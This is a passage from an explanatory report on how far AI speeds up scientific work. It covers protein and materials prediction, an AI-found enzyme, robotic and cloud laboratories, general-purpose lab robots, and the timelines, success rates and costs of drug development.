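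Another objection is that the calculation usually places each element at fixed positions in a perfect crystal at absolute zero, but chemists make most crystals in hot furnaces, where similar elements often mix at random. Josh Leeman and colleagues warned in 2024 that a predicted "new" compound may therefore turn out to be a disordered version of one chemists already know. To fix this, a better AI system would need a different calculation or many more measurements of real crystals, not more accurate predictions of the same calculation's results.

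The list still has some use despite these criticisms. A chemist looking for a battery material can search it for crystals with the right structure and ignore the radioactive ones. But the chemist still has to find out how to make the crystal, whether it is stable in air and whether it works in a battery. GNoME greatly enlarged the list of candidates, but materials scientists already had more than they could test.

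### An enzyme with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported a discovery that depended even more on existing data. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search was equivalent to more than two years of continuous work by a single agent. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them down to 20 for further study. One had repeated DNA sequences like those of CRISPR.

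As of early October, nobody knew what this enzyme system did. CRISPR's repeats puzzled scientists for about twenty years. Biologists now have far better tools and know from CRISPR what to look for, so they may need much less time to understand this system. But this system's repeats are only a clue, and a system that looks like CRISPR could do something quite different or have no practical use.

The agents could find the enzyme because a computer can score how unusual a DNA sequence is. The enzyme's function is much harder to score, because biologists have to put the genes into living cells, change or remove parts of them, and see what happens. Anthropic set up its own laboratory in 2026 to do experiments like these.

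Anthropic also faces a dispute over who found the enzyme first. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic says it gave only high-level direction. It also told the New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, New York Times story in The Irish Times, 2026).

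If the Copenhagen team found the same system independently, the pattern is more likely to be real, but the discovery is weaker evidence that AI can find things people can't. Outsiders would need the full record of the scientists' instructions to determine how much they guided the search. Neither group has announced what the enzyme is for, and that scientific problem remains regardless of how the system was found.

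### When prediction can replace an experiment

Protein design falls between AlphaFold and the unexplained enzyme. In 2026, Claude designed small proteins called binders, which latch onto a chosen target, as many medicines do. It chose where on the target the binder should attach and ran existing design software, using up to 12,500 GPU-hours in a 48-hour session. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, that would cost about $19,000 to $38,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms tested the designs and found that 22% to 35% of them bound, with working binders for 14 of 15 targets.

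At those rates, a laboratory needs to test only three to five designs, on average, to find one that binds. But Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that laboratory testing still takes weeks. Prediction therefore reduced the number of designs to test, but not the time each round of testing takes.

The cases suggest that prediction can replace experiments when scientists already have good data, can score what they care about, and are working on a new problem close enough to ones they have solved.

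| Case | Existing data | What a computer can score | Closeness to known examples | Still needs a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | About 170,000 measured structures | Distance from a measured structure | High for proteins with many known relatives | Fine detail and behaviour in cells |
| GNoME | About 48,000 stable crystals | Calculated energy | Often a known crystal with some elements swapped | Whether anyone can make and use the crystal |
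| Claude's binders | Measured structures, and software trained on them | How well a design should fit its target | Varies with the target | Whether the design binds |
| Claude's enzyme | Very large DNA databases, with no record of what this system does | How unusual the DNA is | Has repeats like CRISPR's | What the enzyme does |

Existing data helps only if it includes the right kind of examples. Journals came to require scientists to deposit protein structures in the public archive, but in most of biology, failed experiments stay in notebooks. Codon cites a study of 221 social science experiments in which journals published 62% of those with strong results and only 20% of those that found no effect. An AI system trained on a similarly selective record would learn too little about what doesn't work.

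The score may matter more than the amount of data. GNoME had plenty of examples and learned to predict the calculated energy very accurately, but a useful material needs more than low energy. AlphaFold's score was much closer to what biologists wanted to know, but its predicted structures were far less useful for other questions, such as how well an antibiotic would bind.

Even the best predictors are less reliable on cases that differ from known examples. AlphaFold's accuracy falls sharply when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences. Existing tools may also be unable to tell apart the candidates that interest scientists most. In an OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra had to choose among five similar proteins and never chose correctly.

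Codreanu's explanation therefore needs revising to account for AlphaFold. AI can move fast where results are now easy to check, as in mathematics, or where scientists have already done enough expensive checks to train a model. Zitnik and colleagues stress easy checking when they attribute progress on old mathematical problems to methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates. Easy checking isn't enough by itself, though, since computers could verify formal proofs decades before AI systems could write important new ones.

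The order in which discoveries appear may also exaggerate the difference between fields. Hall notes that AI companies have turned to proofs partly to show off what their models can do, and a computer-checked proof makes a better announcement than a protein that might not work. Laboratories could already have equally important AI-generated ideas that they have not yet tested.

Researchers in a field without a large store of measurements would have to create one before they could expect a system like AlphaFold. AlphaFold's training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, which collected them from many laboratories over half a century. Machines that run experiments day and night could build a comparable collection much sooner, at least where each measurement is quick.

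## Laboratories in which AI designs or runs experiments

Robots at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mix, bake and measure powders through the night, and software uses each result to choose the next experiment. People who build such laboratories usually describe the benefit as speed. AI can save time by shortening the preparation for an experiment, running more experiments at once, or finding an answer in fewer experiments.

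### The A-Lab's 58 target materials

The University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run the A-Lab. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the lab had tried to make 58 compounds in 17 days. Calculations, including some by Google DeepMind, the company behind GNoME, had predicted that the compounds would be stable.

*Progress and Prospect of AI in ARPES Workflow* (2026), a review of AI in a method for studying electrons in crystals, describes the A-Lab's work as a loop. Models trained on published recipes suggested which powders to mix and how hot to bake them. Robots mixed and baked the powders, then ground up the product and put it in an X-ray beam. The way X-rays scatter depends on how the atoms are arranged, so software could estimate how much of the product was the target. If it was less than half, an active-learning algorithm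 proposed another recipe for the robots to try. The laboratory tried 355 recipes and, by the original count, made 41 of the 58 compounds, or 71%.

But in 2024, Josh Leeman and other chemists re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that it had made no new materials. They thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds. The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can produce almost the same X-ray pattern, so software that looks only for the ordered version may report a new material when the robots have made a known one.

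*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that *Nature* later published a correction. The experiments took 17 days, and correcting the record of what they had produced took about two years. The figure of 41 is not usable as a count of discoveries, but the run was still a real advance in automation, because robots can make a known compound with as little help as a new one.

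Sisson also reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Since powders still need hours in a furnace, the figure probably describes throughput, not the time one experiment takes. People still decide what to look for and keep improving the machines.

### Thousands of reactions in six rounds

In a larger experiment, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' robot laboratory in Boston and asked it to make a protein more cheaply. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses lysate, the contents of broken-up bacteria, instead of living cells. Scientists add DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. Because the ingredients affect one another, a good mixture is hard to find by intuition.

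GPT-5 designed the mixtures, interpreted the results and planned the next round. A program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then dispensed the liquids, kept them warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the protein glowed. Smith, Wong and colleagues count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates over six rounds in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Elsewhere they give a total of 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, the figure OpenAI uses.

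The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that another group had reported in 2025. GPT-5's share of the saving is harder to determine. Smith and colleagues took the older figure from the published paper and did not remake that mixture on their own equipment. Halfway through, Ginkgo's staff also switched to a different DNA design and a better way of preparing lysate. In the next round, GPT-5 got internet access, data-analysis tools and the rival group's paper. Results improved sharply, but all these changes came at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

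Another reason for caution is that some of the saving came from changes GPT-5 didn't choose. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the older mixture. The new one contains less of both, with lysate down from 30% to 25% of the volume and DNA down by about two-fifths, but the laboratory's protocol fixed those amounts. By the published figures, the cost of a litre of mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, and roughly four-fifths of that saving came from lysate and DNA. The rest of the drop in cost per gram came from a 27% higher yield. GPT-5 may deserve much of the credit for keeping the yield high with less lysate, but only a comparison on the same equipment could show that.

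The project is much more convincing as a demonstration of throughput. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one of them, GPT-5 got a unit conversion wrong and filled every well with only glucose and ribose. People wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and tested by hand the liquids that clogged or settled.

The cycle time was much less impressive. The six rounds took six months, and the last three rounds took two months, or about three weeks each. (Scientific American's figure of two months for all 36,000 tests fits only those last three.) Each reaction needed about a day, so most of the three weeks went on other work, such as preparing and running dozens of plates. Better organisation could make this work much faster. But even with a round every day, GPT-5 would have far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes than Karpathy's agent, which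 gets about twelve results an hour.

The cheap test was also an imperfect guide to the expensive one. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes filled by hand, but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid. The search used only one protein. When Ginkgo tried one of the improved mixtures on twelve other proteins, six appeared clearly in a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result may not carry over to other proteins.

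### Recipes and connections

Google's work with its Gemini models mainly shortened the preparation for experiments. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes how a model wrote recipes for growing three semiconductors in a home-built furnace. Each is a sheet one molecular layer thick that forms when hot vapours react on a surface. A recipe that works in one furnace may fail in another because the tubes, gas flows and temperatures differ. Gemini adapted the recipes to the laboratory's equipment within minutes, and all three materials grew at the first attempt.

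Researchers had been growing these three materials in other furnaces for years, so the system was adapting known methods to new equipment. That is useful because scientists can spend a long time doing it by trial and error. But three successes are few, and nobody tested how many attempts an experienced chemist would need for the same task. In a harder test, the system designed a safer route to an MXene, a type of layered compound containing a metal and carbon or nitrogen. The product had a similar layered structure, but Schmidgall's team needs more experiments to confirm where its atoms are.

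Laboratories also lose time connecting their instruments, which often come from different manufacturers and can't exchange data. In August 2026, Anthropic released an early version of its Model Hardware Standard to selected laboratories and manufacturers. Under the standard, each instrument gets software with simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. The software also describes in ordinary language what the instrument does and its safety limits, so an AI agent can operate a machine it has never used.

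Anthropic says the standard cuts the time needed to connect instruments from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Arco Bast, a scientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, where the project began, told Buntz that linking the parts of a microscope for a complicated experiment used to take weeks (*Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, 2026). If an imaging experiment now takes less than a day instead of weeks, most of the time saved must come from set-up, because the microscope doesn't collect each image any faster.

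A laboratory makes that saving once per set-up, not once per experiment. A laboratory that used to spend three weeks connecting its instruments and then a year using them would save about 5% of the total time. The saving matters more to a laboratory that changes its equipment often, or that would otherwise never have attempted the experiment because connecting the instruments was too much trouble.

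Some of Anthropic's partners also reported faster experiments. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran dose-response tests about three times faster than before. In one test, the doses were too high to give a clear curve, so the agent threw the plate away and repeated the test with lower doses. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' reports by the technology company noze, adds that connecting the equipment took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical system from a manufacturer.

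The largest improvement came from QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers. Its lasers must hold a very precise frequency, and when one drifts, someone has to bring it back. Four people had spent several months writing a program to do this, but it worked only 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds. Copies of Claude rewrote the program overnight, testing each version on the real laser. In a blind test, the new program succeeded in 695 of 700 attempts, usually within seconds. In a separate project, Claude ran 363 experiments in 16 hours to tune the laser and reduced the remaining error about tenfold.

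Those 363 experiments took under three minutes each, less time than Karpathy's training runs. QuEra's laser is a physical instrument, but nothing has to grow or heat up, and a sensor gives a clear score at once. The agent could therefore learn by trial and error much as it does with software. This fits the evidence from controlled tests that quick feedback matters more than the subject.

The table shows what each result was compared with. Most of the reports come from companies that sell the AI, the laboratory service or the product.

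| Case | Reported gain | Compared with | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | 41 of 58 targets in 17 days, since disputed | No comparison group | A university and a national laboratory run it |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | 40% lower cost | Another group's published result | OpenAI sells the model, and Ginkgo Bioworks sells the improved mixture |
| Gemini's growth recipes | Three materials at the first attempt | No comparison group | Google sells Gemini |
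| Carnegie Mellon | About 3 times faster | The laboratory's previous method | Anthropic published the result to promote its standard |
| QuEra | Success up from 58% to 99.3% | The company's previous program | Anthropic published the result, and QuEra sells quantum computers |

QuEra's comparison is the most informative, since it concerns the same task at the same company. It also has the narrowest scope.

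### Savings from choosing better experiments

None of these projects measured how many experiments the AI's choices saved. To do that, researchers can run two methods of choosing on the same problem and calculate an *acceleration factor*:

acceleration factor = N(reference) / N(algorithm)

If random choices need 120 experiments to reach a result and an algorithm needs 20 to reach the same one, the algorithm reduces the number of experiments by a factor of 6. Adedire Adesiji and colleagues found that 6 was the median of the published values they collected in *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2025), though the values varied widely. The factor tended to be larger when more ingredients or settings could vary, because random choices then waste more experiments.

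A sixfold saving would greatly shorten a project made up of consecutive trials. The hypothetical laboratory project from the discussion of Amdahl's law took 100 days, with 40 days of thinking and 60 days for ten consecutive trials. If thinking went ten times faster and the trials took a sixth as long in total, the project would take 14 days.

But few scientists choose experiments at random. One of the earliest studies, by Ross King and colleagues in 2004, also compared an algorithm with people. They had a robot work out what certain yeast genes do. Its choices reached a given accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost of random ones, and a third of the cost of always picking the cheapest experiment, but it did only about as well as people who chose experiments for the same problem. The algorithms are much better now, but a factor measured against random choice is still weak evidence of how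 much an expert would gain.

The A-Lab's results allow a rough comparison between active learning and known chemistry. By the original count, recipes based on the scientific literature produced 35 of the 41 compounds, and active learning added the other six. That is a 17% increase in successes, well short of sixfold, and even this figure is uncertain because of the dispute over the products. But the task was harder than in most benchmarks, because active learning was used only after the literature-based recipes had failed.

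The Ginkgo project tested a different way of choosing experiments. In the early rounds, a second language model, told to act as a senior scientist, criticised GPT-5's designs and helped select which to run. Smith and colleagues couldn't show that the designs it rated highly did better. They also didn't try a standard search algorithm on the same problem, so some of the 36,000 reactions may have been unnecessary, though a laboratory has little reason to be selective when reactions are this cheap.

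Better predictions can also reduce the number of tests. Anthropic says that in protein-design projects, 10% to 15% of designs typically bind to their targets. At that rate, a laboratory would test seven to ten designs for each success, roughly twice as many as with Claude's designs. The range comes from projects with other targets, and some targets are much easier than others, so the true saving could be larger or smaller.

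### The delays that remain

Szymanski and colleagues blamed slow reactions for 11 of the 17 compounds that the A-Lab failed to make. Hotter or longer baking might have worked, but it would have kept the furnaces busy for longer, and heat can destroy the compound. Starting from different powders can sometimes avoid a slow reaction, but the Berkeley team could test that only by baking more powder.

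Biological work adds delays before the robots start. For the protein project, Ginkgo's staff grew bacteria overnight, moved them into a larger vessel, then collected, froze, thawed and broke open the cells to make the lysate. A large frozen stock can supply many experiments, so this needn't delay every round, but improving the lysate itself means growing new bacteria. When the Boston laboratory was busy, plates meant to incubate for 20 hours were sometimes left in for up to 30. Buying more incubators would fix that delay.

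Interruptions take up time that automation should have saved. If a rack jams or a powder runs out at the A-Lab at night, the robots often can't recover. A graduate student gets an alert, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. At QuEra, Claude sometimes asked permission for an action it thought slightly risky, and the experiment stopped until morning. The team preferred this to an agent that was too bold with expensive equipment. It was probably right, because a broken lens stops the work for days, whereas an AI researcher can delete a bad program and start again.

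Agents also misdiagnose problems. At the drug company Genentech, Claude was transferring a protein solution when bubbles upset the measurements. It treated the problem as a software error and tried again in the same well, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. After people told it to move to a clean well and mix less, it handled the problem properly for the rest of the run. An experienced technician would know to do this, and Anthropic can presumably teach it. The number of similar gaps will become clear only as agents run more kinds of experiments.

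An experiment's cost depends heavily on what people include. The ingredients for one of Ginkgo's tiny reactions cost less than three cents, at about $1,280 a litre, while the computing for one of Karpathy's runs costs 13 to 25 cents. The three-cent figure leaves out the plates, the robots and the people who run them. Smith and colleagues say that supplies, not staff, account for most of the cost of running experiments in an automated laboratory. But somebody must first buy the laboratory, and a university group that does a few hundred tests a year could find it much cheaper to keep pipetting by hand.

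### General-purpose robots

The A-Lab and Ginkgo rely on fixed machines that do a few things very well, such as moving a plate or dispensing a liquid. But much laboratory work is less regular. Technicians open unusual containers, cut tissue and notice when a label has come off, and a general-purpose robot would have to do the same.

In November, Google DeepMind announced its latest model for controlling robots, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including pipetting, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the previous baseline, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. Without the final success rate for pipetting, it is hard to tell whether a laboratory could rely on the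 model, because a doubling could mean a rise from 40% to 80% or from 5% to 10%.

In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them with 96% success. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took. A 96% success rate could be too low for a long experiment. If a procedure had 20 steps, each with a 96% chance of success, and any failure ruined the sample, only 44% of samples would survive. A robot that could notice and repair its mistakes would do much better.

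Results for fine hand movements were poor as recently as July. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's own scores for the previous version. A robot with human-like hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 40% of attempts to handle a resealable plastic bag. Laboratory work often involves lids and bags. Robots with simple grippers were more reliable, which gives laboratories one reason to redesign tasks to suit the robot instead of waiting for better hands.

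General language models can also control robots to some extent. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave several models control of a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, with a few practice attempts each. Simulations of such tasks leave out most of what makes liquids and living tissue difficult to handle, so even good results would be weak evidence about laboratory work. In Anthropic's tests, language models mostly failed when they had to move each joint themselves, but did better when they supervised a separate controller that had already learned to move. The two kinds of model are therefore likely to be used together.

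### Laboratories for hire

In a cloud laboratory, scientists send instructions over the internet, and somebody else's robots do the experiment. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* (2026), Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor predicts that scientists will plan a study with a chatbot and then press a button to have it done. He also expects humanoid robots to handle mice and slice tissue in the coming years, so that every laboratory can work day and night. He argues that in AI, huge amounts of trial and error have often beaten human expertise, and that the same approach should work in biology because it is at least as hard to understand as the mind.

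James Zou, who builds AI systems for biomedical research at Stanford University, is more cautious about automated laboratories. He told Hall that they can so far do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, that work with animals is much harder, and that existing ones can be too expensive for many users. Hall adds that data for training models of complicated experiments is scarce, and that robots handling real materials raise new safety problems. Zou doesn't doubt that AI can contribute to research, and has himself built virtual laboratories in which AI agents do it.

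Renting could solve part of the cost problem, because many users would share the same robots. It does less to widen the range of experiments that can be automated. A cloud laboratory makes financial sense when many customers want similar procedures, and its machines are least likely to suit unusual experiments.

Ginkgo's project comes close to Albergotti's picture of someone pressing a button, but it still depended on staff and suppliers. GPT-5 proposed so many new ingredients that the staff asked it to rank them, then bought the ones they could find. It also suggested several enzymes that might have made the reactions cheaper to run, but most were not available to buy, so they went untested.

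## Drug development from first idea to approval

Drug development has some of the longest physical steps in science. Ginkgo's robots could test thousands of mixtures in two months, but a new medicine also needs years of tests in animals and people. Drug development is also among the best documented areas of science, because companies and regulators have counted successes and failures for decades.

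Researchers start by choosing a *target*, usually a protein involved in a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it until they have a drug candidate, and test the candidate in animals. They then test it in people in three phases of trials, and a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the results.

| Stage | Main purpose | Typical time | Share that go on | What AI can speed up now |
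|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find a target and a molecule that acts on it | 4 to 5 years | About half | Reading, prediction and molecule design |
| Animal testing | Check that the candidate is safe enough to give to people | About 1 year | About 70% | Planning and reports |
| Phase I | Test safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | Several months | 50% to 70% | Paperwork |
| Phase II | See whether the drug works in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 30% to 40% | Choosing hospitals and finding suitable patients |
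| Phase III | Confirm the benefit, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 58% | Choosing hospitals and finding suitable patients |
| Review | Decide whether to approve the drug | About 6 months for a priority review | Most | Drafting the application |

The discovery time comes from *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The trial sizes and lengths are the FDA's, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated the success rates for discovery and animal testing in 2010. These older estimates are less certain than the success rates for trials because companies rarely announce projects that they drop early.

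Estimates of the success rate differ most for Phase III. The FDA says that 25% to 30% of drugs advance past it, while Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), cites an average of 57.8%. According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, about 7.9% of the candidates that enter Phase I eventually win approval. That total would fit, for example, success rates of 50% in Phase I, 30% in Phase II, 58% in Phase III and 90% at review, which multiply to 7.8%.

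Trials and review take longer in total than the individual phases suggest. Half of the drugs in the 2025 figures took more than ten years to get from the first trial in people to approval, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The median had been 8.9 years in 2024. Finding enough patients for a trial took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). These figures are weak evidence about today's AI, though, because a drug approved in 2025 after ten years entered trials around 2015.

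AI could shorten some of the gaps between trials by helping companies prepare the next trial before the last one ends. Brian O'Dwyer, who wrote the article in Applied Clinical Trials, expects large gains from this, though he is an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. Teslo thinks AI tools help only at the margins unless regulators also change their rules. Neither kind of help shortens how long patients must take a drug before doctors can see its effects.

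### Faster discovery or fewer failures

Suppose discovery takes 4.5 years, animal testing takes one year, and trials and review take ten, for a total of 15.5 years. If AI halves discovery time, the total falls by 2.25 years, or about 15%. Even instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.4 times faster.

A change in the success rate affects how many drugs a company gets for its money. Suppose that for every candidate that enters trials, the company has spent $25 million on discovery and $5 million on animal testing, including failed projects. It then spends $15 million on Phase I, $40 million on Phase II and $150 million on Phase III. These are round numbers close to Paul and colleagues' estimates. In millions of dollars,

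cost per approval = 45/(p₁·p₂·p₃·p₄) + 40/(p₂·p₃·p₄) + 150/(p₃·p₄)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the success rates in the three phases and p₄ is the rate at review. With rates of 50%, 30%, 58% and 90%, each approval costs about $1.12 billion. Published estimates range from $879 million to $2.6 billion.

| Change | Time to approval | Cost per approval | Approvals from $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.5 years | $1.12 billion | 8.9 |
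| Discovery takes half the time and costs the same | 13.25 years | $1.12 billion | 8.9 |
| Discovery takes half the time and costs half as much | 13.25 years | $0.96 billion | 10.4 |
| Phase II success rises to 40% | 15.5 years | $0.91 billion | 11.0 |
| Phase II success rises to 60% | 15.5 years | $0.70 billion | 14.2 |
| Phase II success falls to 20% | 15.5 years | $1.53 billion | 6.5 |

Reducing Phase II failures would therefore increase the number of new drugs more than speeding up discovery would. Halving discovery time would bring every later drug forward by 2.25 years, but unless it also saved money, the company would still get the same number of drugs each year. Doubling the Phase II success rate would give it about 60% more drugs from the same budget. For someone waiting for a particular drug, though, getting it 2.25 years sooner could matter more.

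The advantage of fewer failures depends on how much discovery costs. If AI made discovery free, the cost per approval would fall to about $0.80 billion, the same as if Phase II success rose to 49%. Some people in the Chinese drug industry expect the gains to come from cheaper discovery. Huxiu's *AI制药狂奔之后，突然踩下刹车* (2026) argues that it will let companies pursue more candidates, without making each one more likely to succeed.

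### AI-designed drugs in trials

Rentosertib is the best-known test of how much time AI can save. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how AI identified the protein TNIK as a target and helped design a molecule that blocks it. Getting from target to drug candidate took about 18 months, roughly three years less than usual. The drug then went through a Phase I trial in 78 healthy people.

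The main evidence that the drug works comes from a mid-stage trial in China, published in 2025. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that lung capacity, measured as the air a person can force out after a full breath, rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group that took 60 milligrams once a day. It fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. A rise is encouraging because the disease usually gets steadily worse, but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

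In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase III trial, about five years after the drug's first trial in people. Rentosertib's discovery phase started fast, but the drug shows no sign of having moved through trials unusually quickly.

Another drug, zasocitinib, is closer to approval. In a Phase III trial in people with psoriasis, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for a rival drug, deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, who led the trial, discusses the result in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026). The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

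People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus discovered it using both machine learning and physics-based simulations, and its target was already known. Deucravacitinib, which acts on the same protein, has been on sale since 2022. Software helped find a much better molecule, but it didn't have to work out which protein to block.

By December 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. AIAIAI.FYI's last check, on 18 November, found none, and the FDA's decision on zasocitinib was still months away.

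Several other AI drugs have failed. A Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS didn't get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). *AI in Drug Discovery* lists others, including one from the company Recursion that showed limited benefit. The software company Schrödinger stopped testing a drug in 2025 after two deaths that IntuitionLabs, a firm that tracks the field, describes as related to the treatment.

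Most drugs fail, so success rates are more useful than individual cases. Jayatunga and colleagues made the first count in 2024, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* Among AI-discovered drugs with results, 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives historical success rates of 40% to 65% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. With only ten drugs, the Phase II result is consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

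Newer figures show a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small drug companies' AI-enabled projects had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar companies without AI. The Phase II rates were about the same, and too few of the drugs had finished Phase III to calculate a useful rate.

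One explanation is that Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including whether people tolerate it and how the body absorbs it, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at making molecules but can't yet predict which targets will matter.

The Phase I results may owe less to AI than they appear to. Andreas Bender and colleagues point out that most AI companies work on well-understood targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's comparison doesn't rule this out, since it matches companies by type and size, and most of its AI projects aimed at known targets. If the advantage is real, it is still valuable. In the worked example, raising Phase I success from 50% to 75% would cut the cost per approval by 17%, nearly as much as raising Phase II success to 40%.

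### How well laboratory tests predict effects in people

Drug companies became much faster at testing molecules long before modern AI, yet new drugs kept getting more expensive to develop. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, report that the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, doubling about every nine years. This trend is usually called Eroom's law, the name Teslo uses in *Clinic-in-the-Loop*. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

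Scannell and Bosley argue that the limit is *predictive validity*, or how closely the results of a laboratory test match a drug's effects in people. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues later defined it as the correlation, across many candidate drugs, between a drug's test result and its usefulness to patients. A perfect test would have a correlation of 1 and a useless test a correlation of 0.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose that test results and true usefulness both follow a bell curve, and that a company picks the candidate with the best test result out of n. On average,

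usefulness of the chosen candidate = ρ · m(n)

where ρ is the correlation and m(n) is the expected test result of the best of n candidates, in standard deviations above average. For 1,000 candidates, m is about 3.2. It rises to only 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million. A company that screens 1,000 candidates with a correlation of 0.6 therefore does about as well as one that screens 10,000 with a correlation of 0.5, or a million with a correlation of 0.4.

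On this argument, a small decline in the quality of tests could cancel a thousandfold increase in screening. Scannell and Bosley suspect that such a decline has happened because good laboratory models of a disease lead to good treatments, after which companies have less reason to work on that disease and are left with diseases that have poor models. This hypothesis is hard to check because companies learn how well a laboratory test predicts trial results only after many drugs have finished trials.

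Recursion comes close to a test of the argument. Huxiu reports that Recursion's automated laboratory runs about 2.2 million cell experiments a week, whereas a technician running the more informative tests of how a drug functions may manage about 300 samples a day. That throughput didn't prevent a disappointing result in patients, but one failed drug is weak evidence because about nine in ten drugs in the industry fail.

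Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, provides better evidence. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs that help these rats usually help people. Teslo reports that 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs succeed in Phase III, compared with an average of 57.8%. Scannell and Bosley seem to be right that a good model can greatly reduce failures.

Their argument is a problem for AI that only speeds up screening. A system that could predict which targets matter in people would avoid it by raising the correlation itself. AlphaFold's predicted structures can't do this by themselves. Teslo thinks such predictions would need far more data from people, most of which has to come from trials.

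### Whether better drugs would pass faster

Amodei also wants better predictions, but he expects them to shorten trials as well as reduce failures. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug, for example, extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. He thinks a drug that worked very well could get through trials in about a year. In the worked example, that would save nine years, four times as much as halving discovery time would.

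Statistics support part of this. For a trial with two groups, a common rule of thumb is

people per group ≈ 16 · (s/d)²

where d is the average benefit of the drug and s is how much results vary from person to person. If d is a fifth of s, each group needs about 400 people. If the drug works twice as well, each group needs only 100. Filling a trial that now takes 16.3 months could then take about four, if patients joined at the same rate.

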